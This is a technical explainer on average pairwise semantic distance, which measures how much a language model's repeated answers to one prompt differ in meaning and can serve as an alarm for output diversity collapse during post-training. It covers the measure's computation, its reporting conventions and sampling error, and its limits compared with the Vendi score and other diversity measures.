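# Average pairwise semantic distance as a measure of output diversity and an alarm for collapse

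## What output collapse is and why people measure it

Average pairwise semantic distance measures how much a language model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning. To compute it, a researcher samples several answers, turns each into a list of numbers with a second model, and averages the distances between all the pairs. The average is high when the answers are spread out and near zero when they nearly repeat one another, at least as far as the second model can distinguish them. Researchers use the measure mostly to study output diversity collapse, a large fall in the variety of a model's outputs to the same prompt, usually after further training. Someone training a model might also treat a falling value as an alarm, a reason to stop or change the training run.

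### How one prompt gives many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Because the draws are random, running the same prompt twice usually produces different texts.

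Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one (the formula appears in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), among many other places). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 the most likely token rises to about 0.96 and the other two fall close to zero. At T = 2 the three probabilities become about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the output doesn't vary.

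High temperatures make improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. Most of these tokens are improbable for a good reason, and a few of them can derail a text. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to cut off the unreliable tail of the distribution before drawing. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for example, keeps the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability and discards the rest.

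The software generates each answer independently, so nothing in this procedure stops the tenth answer from repeating the first. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the everyday example of pressing the regenerate button ten times and getting ten distinct texts that often cluster around one idea in slightly different words. Raising the temperature widens the choice of the next token, which doesn't necessarily widen the choice of ideas.

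The number of ideas a model can draw from depends on how it was trained. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then post-trains it, commonly in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimization shows it pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one. Reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and rewards the ones that score well, for instance by passing a mathematical check.

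Post-trained models tend to be more useful than base models but less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through the three stages of post-training, measuring diversity on 15 tasks. The two lines of models that went through all three stages ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's average distance. Which stage caused the loss depended on the training data. Human preferences also contribute to the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that human annotators consistently prefer familiar, conventional text to equally valid but less typical text. A model that learns from such preferences will drift toward the typical answer even if the training algorithm works perfectly.

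### Kinds of collapse

The word "collapse" has several meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse. Output diversity collapse concerns one model's repeated answers to one prompt.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the degradation that sets in as developers train each new generation of models on more and more AI-generated data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) criticizes researchers for sometimes switching definitions within a single paper. In one definition it quotes, from 2023, the model loses the rare content at the edges of the original data in an early phase, and in a late phase its output bears little resemblance to that data. Training on generated text does not make model collapse inevitable. Earlier work that *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes found that stability also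 depends on how good the first model was, how much real data stays in the mix, and how the size of the training set changes. Output collapse, by contrast, can occur in a model that has never trained on its own text.

Different models also converge with one another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee and got the same joke from all three. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The average distance within one model's answers cannot detect convergence between models, because every model could give the same wide spread of answers.

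### A measured case: the Artificial Hivemind

Comparing thousands of answers by meaning is too much work for human readers, so researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents a text. The model that produces it, called an encoder, has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. "The boat drifted downstream" and "the current carried our canoe away" have almost no words in common, but a good encoder should give them arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

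The best-known measurement of collapse by this method is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The team collected about 26,000 real user queries that allow many good answers, and used 100 of them as test prompts. Three people rated each prompt, and for 89 of them a majority considered the prompt open-ended. The team tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.9, and an OpenAI encoder turned the answers into embeddings.

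For 79% of combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Pairs drawn at random from the whole collection, mostly answers to unrelated prompts, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Min-p, a sampling rule that adapts the cut-off to the model's confidence, reduced the most extreme repetition when used at a temperature of 2.0, but 61% of pairs still had similarities above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models returned the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

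These figures are solid as measurements. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a related test on 15 newer models and got an average similarity of 0.805. But they dispute the comparison with random pairs. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay on extra oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so their similarity is near zero. A fairer comparison is between answers to the *same* prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, so much of the high similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

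Some of the effect remains after this correction. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of their own responses and 90.2% of the original team's. But "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same prompts.

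Other work does include a human comparison, though on different tasks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in every one, with differences from small to very large (0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations). Those models are old now, and the study compared many people with repeated samples from a single model. That is the right comparison if the worry is that people will all consult the same model, but otherwise it seems unfair.

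### Why scores for single outputs miss it

Most evaluations grade each answer separately and average the grades, so sixteen copies of an excellent story score the same as sixteen different excellent stories. A better grader wouldn't fix this, because collapse is a property of the set and the grader sees only one answer at a time.

Measuring only a model's win rate can miss a loss of diversity, as results from Karouzos and colleagues show. On a story-writing task, a language model acting as judge preferred the stories from the fully post-trained Olmo 3 models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Over the same training, the average pairwise distance between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct stories among 16 written for one prompt, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

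Writing also becomes more alike when people use AI help. *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of this research, describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 writers. Stories by writers who could get up to five story ideas from an AI were rated 8.1% more novel than stories by those who worked alone, but they also resembled one another more.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a deployed recommendation system that began to show users highly repetitive content while its accuracy figures looked healthy. The team noticed only after one to two weeks, when it audited diversity. Pandey gives few figures for the case, and his simulation holds accuracy flat by design, so it cannot show that accuracy would stay flat in practice. The account is still plausible, because the team had no measure of its outputs as a set.

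### What is at stake

The most familiar concern is that if millions of people brainstorm with a few models, their ideas may become more alike. The size of this effect is unsettled. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled earlier evidence and found that AI help lowered the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, but from only six observations. Lee reports that a newer meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, with 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, found a small but statistically significant effect. The newer estimate deserves more weight because it rests on far more data.

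On contested questions, a narrow set of answers can leave out views that many people hold. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the average distance between answers was 78% lower for the Olmo 3 line trained for step-by-step reasoning than for the base model. The range of factual information may narrow too. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes research in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did.

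Collapse also wastes computation. Many systems sample several answers to a hard problem and keep the best one or take a majority vote, which only helps if the answers differ. If all sixteen attempts contain the same mistake, the last fifteen were wasted. Using several different models is not enough to fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on multiple-choice legal questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

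Narrow outputs can also end up as training data, because developers often train one model on text from another. Jiang and colleagues warn that relying on a single teacher model can reinforce its narrow patterns in the student. Their results on similarity between models suggest that using several teachers may add less variety than developers expect. Output diversity collapse could therefore contribute to model collapse, because the student would need another source to learn anything its teachers no longer produce.

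### What a useful alarm has to do

Average distance takes little compute and, unlike single-output scores, covers the whole set of outputs. To work as an alarm, it must also respond to collapse itself, do so before the harm occurs, and not go off when convergence is benign.

The measure should track the loss of distinct answers, ideas or approaches. A drop caused by a change in length or house style would be a false signal, and rewording the same idea should not bring the number back up. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest there is little room to make these distinctions. With their encoder, typical pairs with different ideas had a similarity of about 0.7, only about 0.3 below identical text.

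A developer can do more about collapse while the training run is still under way, or before someone else trains on the narrow outputs. If the average distance falls only after the harm is clear from other evidence, the drop confirms the collapse too late to serve as a warning.

Convergence can be benign when a model improves. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% per attempt, and the post-trained reasoning model solved 93%. Sixteen samples that used to contain various errors now mostly agree on the correct answer, so the average distance falls because the model makes fewer mistakes. People will soon ignore an alarm that fires every time this happens.

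## How average pairwise semantic distance is computed

To compute the average distance, a researcher needs a set of prompts, a language model to sample from, and an encoder. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the choices that affect the result come before it, when the researcher picks the prompts, sets up the sampling and decides what text to encode. Papers make these choices differently, so their scores are rarely directly comparable.

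### From prompts to a score

The researcher chooses a fixed set of prompts and independently samples n outputs for each, using the same settings. Common values of n are 10, 16 and 50. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks.

The next step is to clean the responses, which includes deciding whether to keep reasoning traces. Reasoning models write a trace of their working before they answer, and the trace is often longer than the answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces, so their figures describe final answers only. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, studied 23 open models in 13 languages and kept the traces of the five models that wrote them. Responses from Qwen3 8B averaged 4,635 characters including the trace, while those from a Qwen3 4B version that writes no trace averaged 2,546,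 so comparing the two models' scores partly means comparing working with answers. Keeping the traces can be right for testing whether a model tries different methods, and *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) embeds reasoning paths for that purpose. But traces need to be handled the same way for every model in a comparison.

Boilerplate causes a similar problem. If every output opens with "Great question! Here is a short story", the outputs look more alike than the stories themselves are, and a model that stops using the opening will seem to have gained diversity. Failed outputs also need a rule. Davey and colleagues dropped 79 empty responses out of 448,500. *SD-E²* (2026), which compares the reasoning strategies inside a single response, gives the maximum score of 1 if there is only one strategy and 0 if there are none. For an alarm, it seems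 safer to record the score as missing when a prompt has fewer than two usable outputs.

The encoder then turns each output into a vector, and the researcher divides each vector by its own length so that all of them have length 1. For such unit vectors, the cosine similarity is just the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Writing zᵢ for the embedding of output i, the score for one prompt is

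D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

There are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, so the factor in front turns the sum into an average. Sixteen outputs form 120 pairs, and 50 outputs form 1,225. D is the expected distance between two different outputs picked at random from the set. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses this formula and calls the result "mean pairwise semantic distance". Karouzos and colleagues call the same quantity SBERT diversity, after the SBERT family of encoders.

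Finally, the researcher averages D over the prompts, giving each prompt equal weight. The result can differ from an average over all pairs pooled together when some prompts have more usable outputs than others. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), which measured distance by shared word pairs instead of embeddings, sampled 32 responses to each question and compared only the correct ones. A question with 32 correct responses has 496 pairs, while a question with two correct responses has only one. Pooling the pairs would give easy questions most of the weight, so the paper averages within each question first.

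### A worked example

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but four arrows in a plane are enough to show how the average behaves. If the arrows point at 0, 10, 20 and 90 degrees, the first three represent outputs that nearly repeat one another, and the fourth represents one that is quite different.

| Pair | Angle between them | Cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° and 10° | 10° | 0.015 |
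| 10° and 20° | 10° | 0.015 |
| 0° and 20° | 20° | 0.060 |
| 20° and 90° | 70° | 0.658 |
| 10° and 90° | 80° | 0.826 |
| 0° and 90° | 90° | 1.000 |

The distances add up to 2.575, and dividing by six gives an average of 0.429. The three pairs that involve the last vector account for 2.484 of the total, or about 96%. Without that vector, the average would be 0.030, so one odd output in four can make a nearly collapsed set look varied.

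The outlier has such a large effect because the average distance is a variance. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) notes that the cosine distance between two unit vectors is half the square of the straight-line distance between them. D therefore equals the sample variance of the embeddings, which is the sum of the squared distances from each embedding to their mean, divided by n − 1. Squaring the distances gives far-off points a lot of weight.

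### A shortcut through the sum vector

There is a way to get D without comparing any pairs. Add up all the embeddings to get a single vector, s, and take the dot product of s with itself. Multiplied out, s·s contains the dot product of every embedding with every embedding. The n products of an embedding with itself are each 1, and every distinct pair appears twice. Subtracting n and dividing by n(n − 1) therefore gives the average similarity over distinct pairs, and

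D = 1 − (s·s − n)/(n(n − 1)).

For the four arrows, s is (2.925, 1.516) and s·s is 10.850. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 12 gives an average similarity of 0.571, so D is 0.429, as before.

The number of pairs grows with the square of n, but the sum takes one pass through the vectors, so its computing time grows only in proportion to n. With 16 outputs per prompt this hardly matters, because encoding the texts takes far longer than comparing 120 pairs. With 100,000 texts there are about five billion pairs, and the shortcut makes a heavy computation trivial.

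The sum vector can also identify the outputs that contribute most to the score. The total distance from output i to all the others is n − zᵢ·s. For the arrow at 90 degrees, this is 4 − 1.516 = 2.484, which matches the total from the table.

The identity also means that D cannot exceed n/(n − 1), which is 1.07 for 16 outputs, because s·s cannot be negative. A single pair can have a distance of up to 2, if its vectors point in opposite directions, but three or more vectors can't all be opposite to one another.

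### One set of outputs, several published numbers

Researchers report the result in several ways. All the values below describe the same four arrows.

| Convention | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Average distance over distinct pairs | 0.429 |
| Average distance divided by 2 | 0.215 |
| Average distance with self-pairs included | 0.322 |
| Average similarity | 0.571 |
| Average similarity times 100 | 57.1 |

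In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) divide the distance by 2 to keep the score between 0 and 1. The average distance for a large set can barely exceed 1, so their scores for large sets can barely exceed 0.5, and 0.4 is near the maximum. Davey and colleagues report similarity instead, so their average of 0.857 for repeated answers from one model is a distance of 0.143. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) multiply similarity by 100, so their 87.28 for Qwen3-8B is a distance of 0.127.

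Programs usually include self-pairs by accident, when they average the whole n-by-n table of distances, including each output's zero distance to itself. This multiplies the true value by (n − 1)/n. The score is 25% too low for four outputs, about 6% too low for 16 and 2% too low for 50, so it rises when a developer samples more outputs, even if the model has not changed.

A reader who knows the convention can easily undo those differences. Removing duplicate texts is worse, because nobody can recover the original score afterwards. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are identical and the last one's embedding is at a right angle to theirs. The average distance is 0.125. After deduplication, only two texts remain, with a distance of 1, so an almost total collapse gets the same score as a set of unrelated texts. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* leaves out self-pairs but keeps identical texts that the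 model produced separately, which is the right rule.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and between models

The same formula can measure three different things, depending on which outputs go into the pairs.

Within-prompt diversity compares one model's answers to the same prompt, and a low value means the model nearly repeats itself. It can miss a model that reuses the same handful of plots for every prompt, because the stories for any one prompt would differ and the calculation doesn't compare stories across prompts.

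To measure across-prompt diversity, Guo and colleagues took one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task and averaged the distances between them. The result depends heavily on how much the inputs differ. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 lines of news text at 0.812 with *emb-diversity*, a software tool with 22 diversity measures. When they mixed in scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text, keeping the total at 1,000 lines, the score rose to 0.952. They also scored essays on the same topics, getting 0.825 for those by people and 0.824 for those by language models. These nearly equal scores are weak evidence that the models vary as much as people do on any single topic, because the spread of topics alone could produce them.

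Pooling all the outputs before averaging would therefore make the score useless as an alarm for collapse. With 500 prompts and 16 outputs each, only about 0.19% of pairs come from the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues measured a drop from 0.32 to 0.12 between the base and reasoning models. If distances between answers to different prompts stayed the same, that drop would lower the pooled score by only about 0.0004.

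Between-model diversity is measured by comparing each of one model's answers with each of another's answers to the same prompt. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, did this for 16 models writing marketing ideas. Mistral Large's answers were similar to one another but far from the other models' answers, so adding it to a group of models would widen the choice of ideas. Its distance from the other models would not help a developer detect collapse within Mistral Large itself.

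The expected distance between answers from two copies of the same model is that model's within-prompt distance, not zero, so a between-model distance is only meaningful when compared with the within-model one. Converted to distances, Davey and colleagues' averages were 0.143 within a model and 0.250 between models, and the between-model distance was higher on all 390 prompts. Switching models therefore adds more variety than resampling one model. Answers by different people were further apart still, at 0.343.

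For an alarm on a training run, the relevant quantity is the within-prompt average.

### Settings that move the score

Raising the temperature often raises the average distance, but sometimes because the outputs become incoherent. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) measured the distance in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. The outputs were nearly the same at low temperatures, and diverse but often incoherent at 1.5 and above. *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that on a benchmark of science questions, diversity under top-p sampling stayed at 0.62 to 0.63 for temperatures up to 1, then rose to 0.73 and 1.00 at higher temperatures, where accuracy suffered.

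Garbled text gets a high diversity score because one garbled text rarely resembles another. Davey and colleagues saw this at an ordinary temperature of 1.0. The smallest Gemma models appeared diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the team read the outputs, they found incoherent strings of characters.

Temperature affects some checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) more than others. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) generated stories with Olmo models at five temperatures and four top-p values, and measured their similarity with a preference model instead of embeddings. Top-p had no consistent effect. Only the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning changed much with temperature. Its self-similarity fell from 99.2 at a temperature of 0.2 to 76.9 at 1.0. The measured gap in self-similarity between two checkpoints can therefore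 depend on the temperature used.

The relationship with temperature can even reverse. In conversations among several models, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that meaning moved most at intermediate temperatures and less at both zero and the highest setting. Guo and colleagues saw no consistent effect of temperature on across-prompt semantic diversity in stories. They found that the ranking of models mostly held as the temperature changed, which is reassuring for leaderboards but doesn't help an alarm much, since an alarm depends on the level of the score.

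Karouzos and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. This probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use, but it prevents a difference in temperature from being mistaken for an effect of training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead raises the temperature until the text becomes unintelligible and plots diversity against quality at each temperature. This gives a better comparison, but a developer would have to sample every checkpoint at every temperature.

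The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. At identical settings, the Olmo 3 base model scored only 0.146 on algebra problems, against 0.540 on story prompts. Even the fully trained reasoning model, which had lost most of its variety in fiction, scored higher on stories than the base model did on algebra. On a monitoring set of half algebra and half stories, the base model would score 0.343. Changing the mix to 70% algebra would lower the score to 0.264, a drop of 23% with no change in the model.

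The wording of the prompt can sometimes affect the distance too. When Bhat and colleagues asked for "Wild Ideas" instead of "Ideas", the distances between models rose markedly. Guo and colleagues asked models to be as creative as possible and found almost no change in the diversity of their stories. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Guo and colleagues measured diversity across prompts, so differences in the prompts' subject matter may have masked the effect. Text that never reaches the encoder can also affect the distance. When Xu and Zhang had Qwen3-8B reason in Hebrew but answer in English, the similarity of its answers fell from 87.28 to 83.66.

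A comparison between checkpoints means little unless everything else stays the same: the prompts and their wording, the sampling rule, the length limit, the cleaning and the encoder. The length limit is easy to overlook. In Davey and colleagues' study, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 18.5% of Qwen3 8B's responses, and a checkpoint that learns to write longer responses will have more of them cut off. The encoder can be hard to keep fixed. Davey and colleagues used one through OpenAI's online service, which gives no version identifier for it, so a user might not notice an update. A developer who saves the raw outputs can embed the old and new ones with the same encoder.

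### Sampling error

The number of outputs per prompt, n, matters less. Any two independent answers to a prompt have the same expected distance, so the average over distinct pairs is unbiased for any n of at least two. Davey and colleagues could therefore compare 50 outputs per model with about three human answers per prompt. They could not have done so with a measure that counts distinct phrases in the whole pool, because phrases repeat more in a larger pool whatever its diversity.

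A small n makes the score noisier, and it is easy to underestimate how much because the distances are not independent. Sixteen outputs give 120 distances but only 16 independent draws. Each output appears in 15 pairs, so one strange answer shifts 15 distances. Let ρ be the correlation between the distances of two pairs that share an output. Each pair shares an output with 2(n − 2) others, so the variance of the average is 1 + 2(n − 2)ρ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. With 16 outputs and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, that factor is 6.6, so the true standard error would be about 2.6 times the one from a formula that assumes independent pairs.

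The usual solution is to bootstrap over whole prompts. The researcher computes one value of D for each prompt, then draws a new set of prompts from the originals at random with replacement and averages their values. Repeating the draw and the averaging thousands of times gives a range of averages, and the middle 95% of them forms a confidence interval. This method needs no assumption about how the pairs within a prompt depend on one another.

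Davey and colleagues did this 10,000 times for the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers. The gap was 0.200, with an interval from 0.186 to 0.214. Resampling whole languages first, then prompts within each language, roughly doubled the interval's width, to 0.169 to 0.228. Prompts in the same language evidently gave similar results. A monitoring set with many prompts built from one template would have the same problem, which resampling whole templates would address.

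If two checkpoints answer the same prompts, the researcher can subtract one score from the other on each prompt and bootstrap the differences. This mostly cancels out stable differences between prompts, such as the large one between algebra and fiction. The comparison of same-model with different-model answers used this method and gave a difference of 0.107, with a narrow interval of 0.102 to 0.111.

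Resampling individual outputs within a prompt with replacement biases the score downward, because some outputs are picked more than once and the copies have zero distance from each other. On average, the score shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n, the same as when self-pairs are included. Generating more outputs per prompt reduces the noise in each prompt's score but not the variation between prompts. Adding prompts reduces the error from both, so it is usually the better use of a fixed sampling budget.

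## What the average leaves out

Very different sets of outputs can have the same average distance, and adding prompts only makes that average more precise. Suppose a model answers a prompt sixteen times but gives only two distinct answers, eight times each, with a distance of 1 between them. Of the 120 pairs, 64 join different answers and 56 join identical ones, so the average distance is 64/120, or 0.533. A model that gives sixteen different answers, each 0.533 away from every other, has the same average.

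### The Vendi score

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that separates these two sets. They took the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct outputs, and it doesn't require sorting the outputs into categories first.

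The calculation starts from the n-by-n table of cosine similarities, with ones down the diagonal. The researcher divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of several perpendicular axes. The first axis takes the largest share that any axis could, the second takes the largest share of what remains, and so on. The shares are never negative and add up to one, so they have an entropy, just as probabilities do. The score is

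V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

It is 1 when all the outputs are identical and n when they are all at right angles to one another.

In the two-answer set, half the embeddings lie along one axis and half along another. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5 and fourteen zeros, so the entropy is ln 2 and V is 2.0. In the evenly spaced set, every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.467. The first eigenvalue is (1 + 15 × 0.467)/16 = 0.5, which reflects what all sixteen outputs have in common. The other fifteen eigenvalues are each 0.533/16 = 0.033. The entropy is 0.347 + 1.701, or about 2.05, so V is about 7.7.

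The size of the gap between 2.0 and 7.7 depends partly on which version of the Vendi score is used. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to a family in which a parameter, the order, controls how much the small eigenvalues count. The usual score has order 1. At order 2 the two sets score 2.0 and 3.75, and at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts, both score 2.0.

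The Vendi score can also fall when diversity is lost but the average distance stays the same. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with colored shapes, but it also applies to stories. Suppose each story is set at sea or in the mountains and ends happily or sadly. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. When all four combinations are equally common, two random stories are 0.5 apart on average. If training leaves only happy sea stories and sad mountain stories, in equal numbers, the average is still 0.5, but the Vendi score falls from 2.8 to 2.0.

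### Why lost modes barely lower the average

A mode is a group of outputs that amount to the same answer, idea or approach. Suppose a model has k equally likely modes, with a distance of 1 between modes and 0 within them. Two independent outputs land in the same mode with probability 1/k, and otherwise they are 1 apart. The expected average distance is therefore 1 − 1/k. (For two modes this is 0.5. The earlier example scored 0.533 because it split exactly eight and eight, and random draws are usually less even.)

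| Number of modes | Expected average distance |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 |

A model that goes from ten modes to five loses half its answers, but its score drops only from 0.90 to 0.80. Going from a hundred modes to fifty lowers the score by only 0.01. Most of the drop happens as the last few modes disappear, so when the score has halved from 0.90 to 0.45, the model has the equivalent of fewer than two modes left.

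In this idealized case, computing 1/(1 − D) fixes the problem by recovering k, but this doesn't work with real embeddings. In the work by Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas were typically only about 0.3 apart. At that spacing, going from ten ideas to five lowers the average from 0.27 to 0.24. If two wordings of the same idea are also 0.1 apart, the average falls from 0.28 to 0.26. It would fall by the same amount, from 0.26 to 0.24, if a model kept five ideas but settled on one fixed wording for each. With enough prompts, a developer could detect a change of 0.02, but couldn't tell from the average alone whether the model had lost half its ideas or just its varied phrasing.

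With the same spacing, the Vendi score reflects the loss of modes somewhat better. When ten modes become five, it falls 25%, from 3.2 to 2.4, while the average falls 11%. But the score for ten ideas is now only 3.2, so it can no longer be read literally as an "effective number of ideas".

The flattening also appears in measured data. When Su and colleagues increased the number of kinds of text in their 1,000-line mixtures from two to four, the average distance rose by 4%, from 0.917 to 0.952, while the Vendi score rose by 47%, from 138 to 203. They also applied the measures to recordings of people reading a fixed set of sentences, where adding a third speaker raised the average distance by 0.134 and adding a fifth raised it by only 0.012.

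Small falls in the average are hard to interpret, but large ones are still informative. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, for example, the average distance and the Vendi score each fell by a little over 60%.

The average is even less sensitive to the loss of rare modes. If answers have distance 1 when they come from different modes and 0 when they come from the same mode, the expected distance is 1 minus the sum of the squared mode probabilities, and squaring a small probability makes it negligible. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, for an average distance of 0.189. If a single answer given 10% of the time replaces the ten rare ones, the number of modes falls from eleven to two, but the average only falls to 0.180. The Vendi score falls more noticeably, from 1.74 to 1.38.

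No formula can detect a mode that is missing from the sample. A mode with 1% probability appears in only about 15% of sets of sixteen outputs. Someone who cares about rare answers needs many more samples per prompt, not just more prompts.

The average can even rise as modes disappear, because maximizing it pushes outputs to the edges of the space and empties the middle. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed sixteen points in a square with sides of length 1 and measured the straight-line distances between them. With four points at each corner, the average was 0.91, the highest possible. An arrangement that looked more varied averaged 0.71.

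The same thing can happen with cosine distance. If a model gives five equally common positions on a political question, with embeddings at 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, the expected average distance is 0.27. If it then drops the three moderate positions and splits evenly between the extremes, the average rises to 0.50. An alarm that fires only when the average falls would not go off. The Vendi score also rises, from about 1.8 to 2.0, so it would not help here.

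### Variety, balance and disparity

These failures are easier to sort out if we split diversity into parts. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) describes the three parts that researchers in several fields now use. Variety is the number of categories present. Balance is how evenly the items fall into those categories. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. For a model's answers to one prompt, the categories would be modes.

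The average distance mixes all three. It is essentially an older index known as Rao–Stirling diversity, which weights the distance between each pair of categories by how common they are:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all pairs of categories,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j, and pᵢ is the share of items in category i. A gain in one component can hide a loss in another. Two equally common modes at distance 1 score 0.50. So do ten equally common modes that are only 0.56 apart. One dominant mode with 70% of the outputs, plus thirty rare modes with 1% each, scores 0.51 if they are all at distance 1. A developer would react very differently to these three models.

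The political example lost variety and gained disparity. The example with ten rare answers lost almost nothing but variety, and variety among rare modes barely affects the average.

Van Dam also objects to pairwise similarities in general. Three stories might all contain a storm and otherwise have nothing in common. In another set of three, the first and second might share a storm, the second and third a dog, and the first and third a lost letter. The similarities between pairs can be identical in the two sets, but the first set contains more distinct elements. In van Dam's worked example with three industries and their occupations, a measure based on the features themselves gives 2.08 for the set with one common feature and 1.89 for the other. No measure calculated only from the pairwise similarities, including the Vendi score, could distinguish the two sets.

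### A benchmark of 21 measures

Some of the same researchers who built *emb-diversity* have tested how well embedding-based measures track each component. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, introduced EmbDivBench and ran 21 measures through it. Each test is a sequence of five datasets in which one component changes and the other two stay the same:

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50.
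- For balance, the datasets range from equal categories to one category with half of all the items.
- For disparity, 50 categories come from 10 broad groups at one end and from 50 different groups at the other.

The benchmark has a simulated tier and a Wikipedia tier. In the simulated tier, the items are random vectors scattered around category centers, which are scattered around group centers. This tier uses no encoder, so any error comes from the measure. In the Wikipedia tier, the items are real sentences, the categories are topics such as anthropology, and the groups are broader domains such as the humanities. The main results use embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder.

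A measure passes if it puts the five datasets in the right order. The team scored this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0.9 if two neighboring datasets are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. They ran every test with five random seeds and averaged the results.

On simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between seeds. None managed that on Wikipedia. The average distance did well on the simulated vectors, though not perfectly, and then its mean correlation fell by roughly half on real sentences. Graph Entropy led the Wikipedia tier with a mean of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The paper's first recommendation is blunt: "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance." (The average distance did better with some other encoders.)

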